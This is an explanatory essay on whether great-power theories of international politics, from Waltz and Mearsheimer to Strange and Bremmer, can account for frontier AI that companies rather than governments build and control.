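# Great-power theories of international politics and AI built by companies and other non-state actors

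## What great-power theories say, and who builds AI

Great-power theories of international politics explain war, peace and alliances by the rivalry of a few very strong states. A great power is a state strong enough that its choices shape the situation of all the others. The great powers were Britain, Russia, Austria, Prussia and France after 1815, and the United States and the Soviet Union in the Cold War. Today they are the United States and China, and some lists add Russia. These theories are state-centric, meaning that they explain international outcomes by the actions of states and treat other actors as background. Scholars use the term non-state actors for organisations or groups that act across borders and are not governments, including large companies and criminal gangs.

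Artificial intelligence is an awkward case for great-power theories. Governments want it for economic and military strength, which is the theories' central subject. But companies design, train, own and run the most capable systems, and some release weaker but still capable ones for anyone to download free. How serious a problem this is for the theories depends on what the theorists claimed, particularly about the role of companies.

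### Waltz: structure and polarity

The best-known great-power theories belong to realism, which holds that states compete for power or security because no authority stands above them. Hans Morgenthau, who started the school after the Second World War, traced the competition to a natural human urge to dominate, as Snyder (2002) recounts in *Mearsheimer's World*, a review essay on the realists. Kenneth Waltz dropped this psychological explanation in *Theory of International Politics* (1979). Monarchies, democracies and communist dictatorships behave abroad in much the same way: they arm, ally against the strongest state and copy one another's armies. Waltz reasoned that behaviour shared by such different states probably has its cause outside them, in how the international system is arranged.

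Waltz called that arrangement structure and defined it by its ordering principle, functional differentiation and distribution of capabilities (Donnelly, 2023, *The Tripartite Conception of Structure*).

- The ordering principle is how the units of a system stand to one another. Inside a country it is hierarchy, with courts and police above the citizens. Between countries it is anarchy, which here does not mean chaos, only the absence of any authority above states that can enforce rules on them.
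- Functional differentiation is the division of labour among the units. A court and an army do different jobs and depend on each other. States under anarchy cannot afford to depend on each other like that, so each one taxes, polices and defends itself. Waltz concluded that states are all alike in function, and dropped this part of the definition for international politics.
- The distribution of capabilities is how strong each state is relative to the rest. Waltz ranked states on population and territory, resources, economic capability, military strength, and political stability and competence, all taken together.

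In Waltz's theory, anarchy is constant and all states do the same jobs, so the distribution of capabilities is the only part of the structure that varies. Waltz simplified further by counting only the great powers. Polarity is the number of great powers in a system, which is unipolar with one, bipolar with two, and multipolar with more. Donnelly reports that scholars still largely take this three-part definition for granted, and argues that it is neither accurate nor fruitful.

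To explain why the number of great powers would affect what governments do, Waltz treated each state, with everyone inside it, as one decision-maker with one set of aims (the unitary actor assumption) and supposed that it wants at least to survive. He then drew on economics to argue that a balance of power can form without any state intending it, just as a competitive market can form without any firm intending it. Once the market exists, firms that ignore it lose money and close, and the survivors copy whoever is doing best. States under anarchy face the same two pressures. A state that neglects its defences may lose territory or disappear, and states imitate successful rivals, as the continental powers and Japan imitated the Prussian general staff after Prussia beat Austria in 1866 and France in 1870.

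A state can answer a threat by its own efforts or by finding allies, and the mix depends on how many great powers there are. When there are only two, each has one rival to watch and can respond mostly through its own efforts. Five great powers form ten pairs of possible rivals, and any of the five may change sides. Waltz (2000) argued that competition is more complicated in multipolar systems than in bipolar ones, partly because of uncertainty about how states' capabilities compare. Waltz therefore expected bipolar systems to be more stable, though other scholars have disputed this. The theory describes broad tendencies, and Waltz did not think it could predict what a particular government would do in a particular year.

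In his book, Waltz uses companies mainly as a model for how states behave. He includes them in a state's "economic capability" when accounting for its power, so IBM's lead in computers in the 1970s counts as an American asset. He deliberately left companies out as actors in their own right.

### Mearsheimer: five assumptions

John Mearsheimer, a political scientist at the University of Chicago, built a harsher version, offensive realism, in *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001). It starts from five assumptions:

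1. No authority stands above states.
2. Great powers have some capacity to attack one another.
3. No state can be certain of another state's intentions.
4. Survival is a state's main goal, since a state that does not survive can pursue no other.
5. States are rational; they calculate how best to survive.

None of the five assumptions is aggressive on its own, but together they give states reason to act aggressively. Mearsheimer (2026) explains how in *Why Realism Explains Contemporary Geopolitical Developments Better Than Alternative Theories*, a lecture in Athens. Analysts can count missiles and submarines, but they cannot be sure what a leader intends, or who will be in charge in twenty years. Mearsheimer recalls that when he worked in US Air Force intelligence, the analysts measured Soviet forces very well but never agreed about Soviet intentions. So a prudent government plans around what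 its neighbours could do to it. Some of them could do it serious harm, and no higher authority would come to its rescue. A government that wants above all to survive will therefore want to be much stronger than its neighbours. The safest position is that of a regional hegemon, the only great power in its part of the world, which in Mearsheimer's view only the United States has reached in modern times. Every other government reasons the same way, and a state that makes itself safer leaves its neighbours more exposed.

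Mearsheimer's usual example is China. Deng Xiaoping advised growing the economy and talking peaceably so as not to alarm the United States and Japan. Mearsheimer answers that the talk didn't matter, because Washington would see the size of China's economy and know that China could turn it into military strength. He doesn't blame China for wanting to dominate East Asia, because Japan copied the Western powers in the nineteenth century and became a great power, while China did not and suffered what the Chinese call the century of national humiliation. In *The Iron Cage of International Anarchy*, Mearsheimer (2026) tells the history of great-power competition since 1800 and looks fifty years ahead. India's World quotes the line "States in anarchy have no choice but to compete" in its summary under the same title.

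It is less clear whether the conclusion follows from the five assumptions. Snyder points out that Waltz would find little fault with them, yet Waltz held that states mostly try to keep their position and stop seeking power once they have an appropriate amount. Snyder restates the disagreement in terms of marginal cost. Security here means the probability that nobody will violate a state's core interests over some period, and states gain it by adding power. A sensible state keeps adding power until the next increment would cost more than the added security is worth. Waltz thinks the returns diminish, so the state stops well short of hegemony, while Mearsheimer thinks a state that is already ahead finds further gains less costly or more rewarding, and so keeps going.

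The five assumptions don't settle whether Waltz or Mearsheimer is right. Snyder concludes that Mearsheimer relies on an unstated premise, that great powers place a very high value on security. That premise is about the states themselves, which makes it an odd basis for a structural theory. Slenzok goes further in *What is Wrong with Mearsheimer's Offensive Realism?* (2025), using Austrian and public-choice economics, which explain politics by the choices of individuals. Slenzok argues that the assumptions about uncertainty, survival and rationality are either untenable or too weak to support the conclusion, depending on how one reads them. Snyder's objection does not refute the milder claim that states have good reason to watch each other's strength when they cannot read each other's intentions. Waltz and Mearsheimer both accept this claim, which is enough to make a rival's lead in an important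 technology worrying.

In his 2001 book Mearsheimer distinguished military power, mainly armies, from latent power, the wealth and population a state can use to raise them. For the period before 1960 he measured wealth by iron and steel output and energy use. Steel from the Krupp works counts as German power on that measure, whatever the Krupp family wanted, because he deliberately left out the wants of people inside the state. In Athens he said that domestic politics lies on his theory's cutting-room floor, but conceded that it sometimes matters. *The Israel Lobby and US Foreign Policy*, which he wrote with Stephen Walt, blames a domestic lobby for American policies that make no strategic sense, and he agrees with critics that the book contradicts his theory. He accepts the exception because he thinks such cases are few and mostly minor.

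### Power transitions and leading industries

Waltz and Mearsheimer mostly ask what states do about a given distribution of power, while power transition theorists ask what happens when it shifts. In *World Politics* (1958), A. F. K. Organski pictured the world as a pyramid, with one dominant state at the top that largely makes the rules and benefits from them. Countries industrialise at different times, so a populous latecomer can catch up through growth at home, regardless of alliances. The danger of war is greatest when a challenger that dislikes the existing rules becomes about as powerful as the dominant state. This reverses balance-of-power thinking by treating near-equality as more dangerous than a wide gap. Organski and Jacek Kugler tested the idea in *The War Ledger* (1980), using national product to measure power. They found that major wars among the leading contenders broke out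 only where one was overtaking another, and even then only about half the time, so overtaking is more like a precondition for such a war than a sufficient cause. Companies appear in this theory only through what they add to national product.

Another group of writers ties the rise of powers to particular industries. Robert Gilpin, in *War and Change in World Politics* (1981), argued that a leading state loses its advantages through diffusion, the spread of a technology from those who first made it to others who can use it, while having to spend more to hold its position. Eventually a rival expects to gain more from changing the system than it would lose in the attempt. George Modelski saw cycles of leadership lasting roughly a century, and with William Thompson, in *Leading Sectors and World Powers* (1996), linked them to bursts of innovation in cotton textiles and then railways for Britain,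 and in steel, electricity and later cars for the United States. The historian Paul Kennedy, in *The Rise and Fall of the Great Powers* (1987), covered five centuries and found that the side with more productive resources usually won long great-power wars, and that powers declined when their commitments outgrew their economies. More recently, Jeffrey Ding, in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), has argued that inventing a general-purpose technology such as electricity matters less than spreading it across a whole economy faster than rivals do.

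If AI is a new leading industry, these theories fit it most easily. They also come closest to giving companies a role, since the history of cotton or cars is largely a history of firms. Even so, they treat a firm's success as its country's. They count Ford's assembly lines as an American lead, and whether Ford would have done what Washington asked makes little difference to the argument.

### Who builds frontier AI

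Scholars have applied this way of counting power to AI. Bhaso Ndzendze and Tshilidzi Marwala, in a 2023 book on AI and theories of international relations, measure an "AI balance of power" by states' innovation scores, AI patents and technology exports. A patent that Google files raises the American score. Arsenault (2023), in a review of the book, grants that the model captures domestic industry's role in a state's access to technology, but objects that patents vary greatly in value and that software, unlike conventional arms, is hard to count. Ndzendze and Marwala also see large technology companies playing a growing role in world politics, as Arsenault notes, but their index does not measure that role.

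At the end of 2026, the strongest publicly available models come from three American companies: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. These are frontier developers, companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. Chinese companies such as Moonshot and Alibaba are some months behind. Chinese developers also make the best open-weight models, which are models whose trained parameters are published so that anyone with enough hardware can run or alter them. No other country is close. In *The AI Balance of Power*, Segal counts forty notable models from the United States in 2024, fifteen from China and three from Europe.

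Governments take part mainly as customers, regulators and funders. The US military used Anthropic's Claude model to support operations in Iran. The US government funds much less research than private investors do, and it has done little so far to regulate AI. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, finds that only money and physical limits constrain AI development. The Chinese government has more control over its companies. Segal writes that the interests of Chinese technology firms and the state do not always overlap, but he has little doubt that the Communist Party is in command and steers private effort towards its own goals. Chinese and American AI companies may therefore be rather different kinds of actor.

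From 1942, the US Army ran the Manhattan Project to build the atomic bomb. The government paid for the plants and owned the weapons, and companies such as DuPont worked for it under contract. With AI, by contrast, companies raise the money, decide what to train and own the result, and governments buy access.

Segal calls the AI world bipolar, with the United States and China as the poles. This judgement uses Waltz's terms, and it works only if companies are counted toward the country where they have their headquarters. Ferguson describes two simultaneous races, one between two superpowers and the other among a handful of companies. Great-power theories can account for the first, but the second has no obvious place in them because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google compete within a single pole. Segal describes the frontier labs as both "indispensable partners for states and powerful geopolitical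 actors in their own right", but a theory that treats each state as a single actor can't also treat the companies inside it as actors.

So the theorists count states, although the organisations with the capability are not states. In *Theories of AI and the Necessity of Moving Between Disciplines*, Burton asks whether AI calls for a revolution in theory or whether scholars already have the tools. He leans towards the existing tools, including realism, because people build and use AI inside political systems that scholars already know a good deal about, but he wants the theories refined. Others think the problem is deeper. The positions in the debate are that states still decide, that AI companies are international actors in their own right, that states and companies hold power jointly, and that power is spreading to small groups.

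## The case that states still decide

Waltz faced an earlier version of this problem in the 1970s. Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, two American political scientists, argued that trade and investment were giving power to many actors besides states, including multinational corporations, and that realism had become dated. Waltz and Gilpin both defended the state-centric view with arguments that its defenders still use. Benjamin Cohen, a friend and former colleague of Gilpin's, describes the debate in Danspeckgruber's *Robert Gilpin and International Relations* (2012).

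### Why companies do not count as great powers

Waltz wrote in *Theory of International Politics* that "states are not and never have been the only international actors." He argued that theorists define a structure by its major actors, not by everyone who does well inside it. Economists likewise call an industry an oligopoly when a few firms are large enough to affect the price, however many small firms also trade there. Waltz thought theorists would need a theory without states at its centre only if other actors came to rival or surpass the great powers, so showing that a company is richer than Portugal does not refute his argument.

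Waltz accepted that governments may leave companies alone for long periods, but he thought companies had this freedom only because governments permitted it. He argued that governments let informal rules develop while those rules suit them, but "when the crunch comes, states remake the rules by which other actors operate". In 2000 he called nuclear weapons the greatest change within states in modern history, and perhaps in all of history, but he still thought every state had to look after its own security. His example is less useful for AI, because governments owned all the nuclear weapons.

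Gilpin's defence was historical. He argued in *U.S. Power and the Multinational Corporation* (1975) that American companies spread abroad after the Second World War because the United States had created a political order with room for them, as Britain had done for free trade in the nineteenth century. In *The Political Economy of International Relations* (1987), he traced the idea to his time in France, when President Charles de Gaulle was trying to drive American companies out of the European Common Market. De Gaulle failed because West Germany would not support him. Gilpin saw an unspoken bargain in which the United States defended West Germany and West Germany protected American investment. He thought the American companies would not have survived in the Common Market if West Germany had followed de Gaulle.

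The output of American multinationals came to about $140 billion in 1969, and only the American and Soviet economies were larger. Gilpin nevertheless found "little evidence" that the multinational "as an independent actor" had much effect on international politics.

Gilpin's evidence shows that companies depended on an order that states maintained. This is a narrower claim than "states decide", because companies could depend on that order without doing what their home governments wanted. Gilpin acknowledges that American companies and American foreign policy conflicted many times. In 1973, for example, Americans saw their own oil companies as helping the Arab embargo. President Reagan later tried to stop Western companies from supplying a Soviet gas pipeline, but France and Britain ordered firms on their soil to deliver anyway, and he lifted the sanctions in November 1982. In that case, other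 governments prevailed rather than the companies. Gilpin also worried that companies could weaken the home state they depended on in the long run. As Kirkus Reviews summarised the 1975 book, investment abroad earns short-run profits while it undermines the investor's strength at home.

Stephen Walt, a realist at Harvard, updated the case in *Big Tech Won't Remake the Global Order*, a column for *Foreign Policy* in November 2021. Ian Bremmer, a political scientist who runs a consultancy, had claimed that the largest technology companies now rival states. Walt answered that in an emergency such as the 2008 financial crisis, people turn to the government, not to Tim Cook, then the head of Apple. Alex Pentland of MIT called this a false choice, because both states and non-state actors use new technology to gain power, as they did with guns and banking. Walt could accept that and still hold that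 governments prevail when the two sides want different things, and his best evidence for this is what governments can take away.

### What a government can withhold

A frontier developer needs many things that it cannot produce for itself, and governments control access to most of them.

- Territory: data centres, staff and customers all have to be somewhere, and the government there can shut them down or keep the company out. Apple removed a Koran app at the Chinese government's request, as The Week's *Is Big Tech its own country?* points out in reply to Bremmer. Working in many countries is no escape. Craig Kafura of the Chicago Council on Global Affairs, in Star Tribune's *Big Tech is a growing geopolitical force*, says it leaves companies "beholden to multiple governments".
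- Law: companies exist because legal systems recognise them. Walt lists limited liability, legal personhood and Section 230, the American rule that shields websites from liability for what their users post. Bremmer himself concedes in GZERO Media's *Is it time to bow before our tech overlords?* that corporations are "state creations". Laws can also compel. In 2023 President Biden used the Defense Production Act, a law from 1950, to make developers report safety tests and large computing clusters.
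- Force: a government can send police to a data centre, and the company cannot respond in kind. It also relies on somebody else's army to protect its buildings in a war.
- Energy permits: a large data centre needs land, a grid connection and sometimes its own power station, and public authorities have to approve each of these. Fortune reported in October 2026 that Google had received an instruction to halt work on data centres in Finland, after it cleared an estimated 250,000 trees before the environmental review was complete.
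- Export licences: in 2020 the US Commerce Department began to require a licence for chips that any factory in the world made to Huawei's designs with American equipment or software. TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer of Huawei's best chips, stopped supplying them. Walt uses Huawei's shortage as an example of state power. But in 2023 Huawei sold a phone with an advanced chip from a Chinese factory, so the rule also gave China a reason to need American permission less.
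- Visas: developers recruit from all over the world, and governments decide who may enter and work. In September 2025 the Trump administration put a $100,000 fee on new petitions for the H-1B visa, which American technology companies use to hire skilled foreigners.
- Procurement: governments are large customers and can take their business elsewhere. They can also warn others off. In February 2026 the US secretary of war announced that he was having Anthropic designated a supply-chain risk, as ECAEF's *The battle for AI sovereignty* recounts.

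How much these powers matter depends on which government holds them. Finland can stop a data centre, but Google can build in another country, and Finland cannot decide what Google trains. The United States is in a much stronger position because the leading developers have their headquarters, most of their staff and much of their computing power there. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, an essay from mid-2026, says that American labs need the government's support for chips, power, permitting, procurement and access to foreign markets. The Chinese government has further means of control, including cybersecurity reviews, compulsory registration of models and a say in who gets computing power. The list is therefore good evidence that two great powers can stop the companies based in them, but weaker evidence that states in general can. This is not a problem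 for Waltz's theory, which counts only the great powers.

### The government project that Aschenbrenner forecast

In *Situational Awareness*, a long essay published in June 2024, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner forecast that by 2027 or 2028 the US government would have some form of project to build artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most intellectual work). He expected AI to become decisive for military power and thought start-ups could not protect it from Chinese spies. Once officials understood this, he argued, they would not leave it to a start-up. He expected the leading researchers to move to a secure site, while the companies might stay formally private and work with the government much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do.

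When he wrote, the United States had for years left AI development to the private sector, as Buchanan and Collins's *The AI Grand Bargain* describes. The government has since become much more involved with the companies. In 2026 Anthropic withheld a model called Mythos from general release because of its skill at finding weaknesses in software. The Cairo Review cites reports that the National Security Agency, the American signals-intelligence service, was using it to look for vulnerabilities in Chinese networks. An executive order in June set up a voluntary 30-day process for developers to give the government access to new models before release, but rejected any licensing requirement. Several AI executives reportedly believe that the government now expects early access whether or not the law requires it.

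An essay in the Cairo Review calls this "soft nationalization" and predicts that Washington will proceed in stages, first demanding information, then attaching conditions to training and release, and then drawing the developers into classified work. It would seize the companies only if those steps failed or a crisis intervened. A takeover would raise questions of compensation, liability, intellectual property and constitutional law that nobody could settle quickly, so the government has good reason to take the indirect route for as long as it works.

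The dates Aschenbrenner predicted have not yet arrived, and he may still turn out to be right. He was right that the security agencies would become involved. But at the end of 2026 the agencies are still customers and evaluators, and the companies still control what they build. The claim that states decide would have fit a government laboratory in 2026 and apparently also fits the absence of one, so it is hard to know what the claim rules out.

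### Why a rival may treat companies as part of the state

Other writers treat the state as the central actor without forecasting a takeover. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), best known for proposing deterrence by sabotage, starts from anarchy among states, as Waltz did, and adds that AI could change both the economic and military foundations of a state's power.

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, defend the choice explicitly. They worry that a rival might start a preventive war if it feared that the United States was about to gain overwhelming power through AI. They ask how the US government could credibly promise not to use such power to destroy other states. The obvious objection is that companies, and not the government, seem to have the strongest motivation and ability to build this technology. Patell and Guest give three reasons for focusing on the government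 all the same:

1. The government can buy strategic capabilities from companies that remain independent. The Pentagon has already made awards with a ceiling of $200 million to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.
2. The government and the companies may become more closely intertwined in future, as Aschenbrenner expected.
3. Rivals may believe that the ties are close even if they aren't. After AlphaGo, a system from Google's DeepMind, reached superhuman strength at the board game Go, Chinese military researchers consistently treated DeepMind's abilities as an extension of American state power.

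The first reason holds only while the companies are willing to sell, and the second is a forecast. The third is the most interesting because it doesn't require states to control the companies. By Mearsheimer's reasoning, a Chinese general who believes that Anthropic works for Washington will plan accordingly. According to the Cairo Review, Chinese analysts take the presence of Anthropic engineers at the NSA as proof that Washington will not let private values override national security, while American analysts often regard Chinese labs as effectively nationalised.

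This supports the unitary actor assumption as a description of how governments see each other, but it does not make the assumption true. The difference matters for Patell and Guest's own proposal. If Beijing overestimates Washington's control, it will blame Washington for decisions that a company made alone. And a promise of restraint is worth little unless the government can bind the companies. Patell and Guest discuss, for example, writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into model specs, the documents that set out how a model should behave. Developers write those documents, so the government would need their help to keep its promise.

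### Two AI blocs

In 2026 the two leading AI powers began to organise other countries into groups, much as a realist would expect. The United States leads Pax Silica, a group meant to strengthen AI supply chains. China inspired the World AI Cooperation Organization, which aims to shape how the world governs AI and has 29 founding members, including Russia and Pakistan. According to the Associated Press, in Fortune's *As the US and China divide the world into AI blocs* (2026), other governments face a choice between the most advanced American chips and models and cheaper, open Chinese systems.

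Kazakhstan has so far refused to choose a side. Its AI minister went to Washington in June to join Pax Silica and three weeks later was in Shanghai for the Chinese group's signing ceremony. The country has critical minerals and cheap electricity that both sides want. This year its government signed a deal worth up to $10 billion, involving the chipmaker Nvidia, for a "data center valley". Chinese direct investment in the country reached a record $2.8 billion in 2025. The US State Department has warned that no country can be a trusted partner in Pax Silica while it substantively engages in initiatives that advance "a competing vision". Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, thinks the rivalry gives such "swing countries" power.

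The blocs are good evidence for the state-centric view in that governments negotiate the memberships and threaten to withdraw them. But they are not military alliances, and hedging by a country of 21 million people is weak evidence about whether the great powers control their own companies. Companies also supply most of what each side offers. Washington can make access to Nvidia's chips conditional because it controls the export licences, which supports Walt's argument. Beijing has less control over open models that anyone can already download.

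### The cost of taking control

Walt's argument and the list of levers show that the United States and China *could* take control of their AI companies, but not that they do. A defender of Waltz may answer that governments don't have to use this power for it to influence companies. Companies know what a government could do and adjust in advance, just as most people pay their taxes without a visit from the police. This is plausible, but it means that quiet cooperation doesn't prove state control, since companies that fear the government and companies that agree with it behave the same way. An observer can distinguish them only when a company and its government openly disagree, as Anthropic and Washington did in 2026.

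Government control may also make private experts less competent. *The competence–control trade-off in military AI innovation* (Johansen and Kruck, 2025) examines how the United States has tried to direct the private experts behind autonomous weapons. A government wants these experts to be as capable as possible, but it also wants to prevent them from doing poor work, building the wrong things or letting technology reach a rival. Experts are most useful when they are free to use their own judgement, so more control means less competence. Johansen and Kruck argue that a government's choice between the two depends on how fast the technology is changing and how intense the rivalry with other states is.

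| | Moderate rivalry | Strong rivalry |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate technological change | The state and companies pool their capacities | The state builds its own expertise so that it can do without companies |
| Strong technological change | Voluntary guidelines with little enforcement | Binding rules with monitoring and penalties |

Over recent decades, they find, the United States has moved from pooling capacities to voluntary guidelines, then to attempts at building expertise inside the state, and then to binding rules. It has not settled on any of these because each left policymakers dissatisfied. This counts against the usual state-centric expectation that a government will build up its own capacity and depend less on private experts, and against the opposite view that governments will simply leave innovation to the market.

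Frontier AI in 2026 belongs in the bottom right of the table because the technology is changing quickly and the rivalry with China is strong. Yet the June executive order relied on a voluntary process and refused to introduce licences, so the American government has so far asked for less than it could legally try to require. Binding rules may still follow, or a pattern from autonomous weapons may not apply to products that companies also sell to the public.

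China is the harder test, because its government can compel companies far more easily. Even there, The Cairo Review finds risks in nationalising a frontier lab, which could lose its best researchers or become slower as it answers to officials. The lab might then fall behind despite privileged access to computing power, whereas a seized steelworks can go on making steel. Chinese policy documents stress pay, the movement of talent and support for private firms, which suggests that Beijing is aware of the problem.

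### Retreating to the long run

Waltz also defended his theory in a 1996 essay by separating a theory of international politics, which explains why states in similar positions behave alike, from a theory of foreign policy, which would explain why they behave differently. He offered only the first. On this view, it doesn't matter much whether Washington controls Anthropic this year. If AI is important to power, a great power that fails to use it will lose ground, and in time either it or its successor will learn to use it.

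Mearsheimer finds this unconvincing. In *Reckless States and Realism*, he argues that the actions of great powers largely determine international outcomes, so a theory that cannot predict those actions can hardly predict the outcomes reliably. The Cold War shows what such a theory leaves unexplained. Taliaferro, Lobell and Ripsman note in *Neoclassical realism, the state, and foreign policy* that having only two great powers after 1945 made some competition between them likely. This does not explain why the United States chose to contain the Soviet Union when it could have agreed to divide Europe into spheres of influence.

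AI makes the retreat to long-run explanations even harder to defend. Such explanations can leave out short-run mistakes when a state that falls behind can catch up. But many of the people who consider AI decisive for power also think that an early lead could grow. Patell and Guest mention this possibility, though they stress that nobody knows whether overwhelming superiority is achievable. If a small lead compounds, a company's decision in one year about what to train or whom to sell to could affect the distribution of power for decades. A theory that sets such decisions aside as short-run detail would then miss a cause of what it is meant to explain. Waltz's defence is much stronger if leads keep eroding, as they did with cotton and steel.

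### The neoclassical realist repair

Some realists have responded to this kind of gap by looking inside the state, an approach Gideon Rose named neoclassical realism in 1998. Its followers still see anarchy and relative power as the main causes of what states do over the long term, but they add what Taliaferro and colleagues call an imperfect "transmission belt" between international pressure and policy. Leaders may misread a threat, or read it correctly but fail to raise the money, soldiers or technology to meet it.

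Fareed Zakaria's history of the United States after the Civil War, which Taliaferro and colleagues cite, uses state power to explain why the country became a great power later than its size would suggest. The population and economy grew enormously, giving the country plenty of what Zakaria calls national power, but the federal government was bad at drawing on it, so state power lagged behind. *State building for future wars* (Taliaferro 2006) defines state power as the relative ability to extract and mobilise resources from society, traces it to a state's institutions, nationalism and ideology, and illustrates the idea with six great powers over three hundred years. *Neoclassical realism and resource extraction* (Taliaferro 2012) compares China and Japan, which both faced Western imperialism in the nineteenth century. Qing China could not mobilise the resources to defend itself, while Japan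 built a modern army and navy.

The distinction fits AI well. The United States has stronger companies and hence more national power in AI, but the Chinese government has more authority over its companies. A realist who counts only chips and models, or who assumes that every government can use whatever its companies own, would miss this difference in authority.

It is less clear that a state's authority over AI companies produces the expected results. The Cairo Review reports no evidence that Chinese AI labs are deeply involved in their country's military industry, whereas the Pentagon and American intelligence agencies already use American models. Secrecy may explain part of the difference. But a government with money and willing suppliers may get more help from companies than one that can order them to cooperate, in which case authority over companies is a poor measure of state power.

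Neoclassical realists have long had this measurement problem. *State capacity, military modernisation and balancing* criticises them for implying that a capable state turns its capacity directly into military strength, without specifying how. Some have even suggested measuring capacity by military spending, which makes the explanation nearly circular. The same problem can arise with AI. If the evidence that Washington has state power over Anthropic is that Anthropic complied, then state power cannot explain why it complied. An independent measure would have to be based on things like legal authority, the company's dependence on government contracts, and whether the government could find others to do the work.

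Neoclassical realists treat companies as resources that a government mobilises or as domestic groups that obstruct it. This works for a steelmaker that sells to its own country's army, but less well for a company that bargains with several governments at once and wants different things from each.

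## The case that AI companies are international actors in their own right

Nye and Keohane, two of Waltz's opponents in the 1970s, wrote in *Transnational Relations and World Politics* (1971) that states "have been and remain the most important actors in world affairs" and nearly monopolise organised force. But they argued that state-centric theories predict badly, because banks, churches, unions and companies deal with foreign governments and with each other without going through a foreign ministry. An analyst could therefore know the policies and strength of every government and still predict the wrong outcome.

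### Private foreign policies

Nye and Keohane defined a significant actor as any "somewhat autonomous individual or organization" that controls substantial resources and has political relationships across borders. They counted a relationship as political if someone deliberately uses resources to make others behave differently, so an oil company that works to keep a producing country stable qualifies. Some of these organisations have what Nye and Keohane called private foreign policies, which may conflict with a government's. They thought Britain's dispute with Iran in 1951–1953 and America's with Cuba in 1959–1961 would be hard to understand without considering the oil companies, whose actions almost certainly made both disputes worse.

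They also described how the US government used IBM to carry out its foreign policy. In the mid-1960s it tried to slow France's nuclear weapons programme by forbidding IBM's French subsidiary to sell certain computers to the French government. IBM had the resources and the foreign relationships, but no foreign policy of its own. Whether a company is an actor or a government's instrument can therefore change from case to case.

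Much of the popular evidence for company power compares the size of companies with that of countries. This evidence is weak because the comparisons use mismatched measures, and even a fair comparison would be little evidence of what a company can make anyone do. Nye and Keohane cite a count showing that in 1965 some 85 companies each had annual sales larger than the national product of 57 members of the United Nations. But sales include everything a company bought from other firms, while national product counts only the value added. Newman (2026), in *The table Carney wants a seat at?*, puts Nvidia's stock-market value just below Germany's annual GDP. But a stock-market value reflects all the profits that investors expect in future, while GDP is one year's output.

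A better argument in the 1971 essay is that even a government that wins every open confrontation with companies may change its policies beforehand to avoid the harm another would cause. Waltz's defenders make the same argument about companies, which may change their plans to avoid a confrontation with a government.

Nye and Keohane did not expect such companies to be stateless. In 150 American multinationals of the 1960s, foreigners made up 21 per cent of employees but only 1.5 per cent of managers. Nye and Keohane called an organisation "geocentric" only if it had lost all special ties to one or two countries, and few organisations had. Frontier developers have kept such ties too, but by this standard their American character does not by itself disqualify them as actors.

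### Strange's four structures

Susan Strange, a British scholar of international political economy, thought the American debate had neglected where power comes from. In *States and Markets* (1988), she distinguishes relational power from structural power. Relational power is the ability to make someone do what they otherwise wouldn't. Germany used it in 1940 to make neutral Sweden let German troops cross its territory. Structural power is "the power to decide how things shall be done". Her examples include Lloyd's of London, the insurance market. Lloyd's doesn't threaten anyone, but anyone who needs insurance against a large risk has to accept its way of doing business.

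Strange traced structural power to four sources, which Gwynn, in *Trade as a Secondary Structure*, quotes as control over security, production, credit, and "knowledge, beliefs and ideas". She pictured them as the four sides of a pyramid. A frontier developer's position is very different on each side:

- Security is the framework in which some people protect others and gain a say over their choices by doing so. Developers have no forces and cannot defend a country. They come closest in cyber defence, where a company whose model finds weaknesses in software can decide who hears about them first.
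- Production covers what people make, who makes it, for whom, by what method and on what terms. Developers decide which models to build and which customers may build on them. As other businesses move work onto these models, the developers' terms affect more of the economy. But the developers themselves depend on chipmakers and electricity suppliers.
- Finance, or credit, covers who can borrow and on what terms. Developers are weak here because they spend other people's money, and investors who lost confidence could stop them.
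- Knowledge covers what people discover and believe, who has access to it, and on what terms. This is where developers are strongest. They decide what a model will and won't answer, who may use it, and whether to publish what it finds.

A frontier developer has considerable structural power over knowledge, some over production and little over finance or security, while the US government has plenty over all four. The developer's power is also less secure than Lloyd's was, because a customer who dislikes Anthropic's terms can try OpenAI or Google. Together, the three companies have much more influence over how people use AI than any one of them has alone.

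*Strangely inspired*, an article that tries to revive Strange's framework, emphasizes that her structures interact. For AI, this interaction may matter more than strength in each structure taken separately. A company's lead in knowledge could become an advantage in security, for instance by exposing weaknesses in a foreign army's software. The framework does not settle whether the company or its government would control that advantage.

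Strange, in *The Retreat of the State* (1996), went further and argued that governments had lost authority over who gets what. Some of that authority had gone to bodies as different as mafias, international bureaucracies and the six largest accounting firms, and some had disappeared. She attributed much of this to technology. New products cost more to develop and became obsolete sooner, so companies had to sell worldwide to recover the cost, and governments began competing to attract them. The description fits frontier AI well. However, Strange's 1988 book had made two points that Waltz would have agreed with: that markets can dominate only where those with authority let them, and that economic power needs the legal and physical security that political authority provides.

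### What the technopolar writers claim

Bremmer applied the argument to technology companies in "The Technopolar Moment", published in *Foreign Affairs* in 2021. He opened with the aftermath of the attack on the US Capitol that January, when Facebook and Twitter suspended President Trump's accounts, and Amazon, Apple and Google cut off Parler, a social network popular with his supporters. No court or agency had ordered them to. Bremmer concluded that such companies exercise a kind of sovereignty over digital space. He distinguished among companies that want open world markets, companies that align themselves with a home government, and founders who expect technology to replace the nation-state.

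In *What is a technopolar world?*, Bremmer argues that companies control data, servers and, above all, algorithms. In a technopolar world, these would determine influence, and territory and military strength would matter less. He thinks companies have an advantage because they dominate online life and own the infrastructure that a modern economy runs on, but he also says that the world is not yet fully technopolar. Walt replies that people turn to governments in a crisis, an objection that is strongest against the full version of Bremmer's thesis. In 2025, Bremmer gave more weight to the fusion of company and state power.

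In 2023 Bremmer and Mustafa Suleyman extended the claim to AI in "The AI Power Paradox". They argued that a few companies control the most advanced systems and that governments lack the expertise and direct control to regulate them alone, so companies should help negotiate international rules. Suleyman had co-founded DeepMind and was then running another AI company, Inflection, so he had an obvious interest in that conclusion. He and Bremmer also expected the technology to spread quickly, which would weaken the companies' control.

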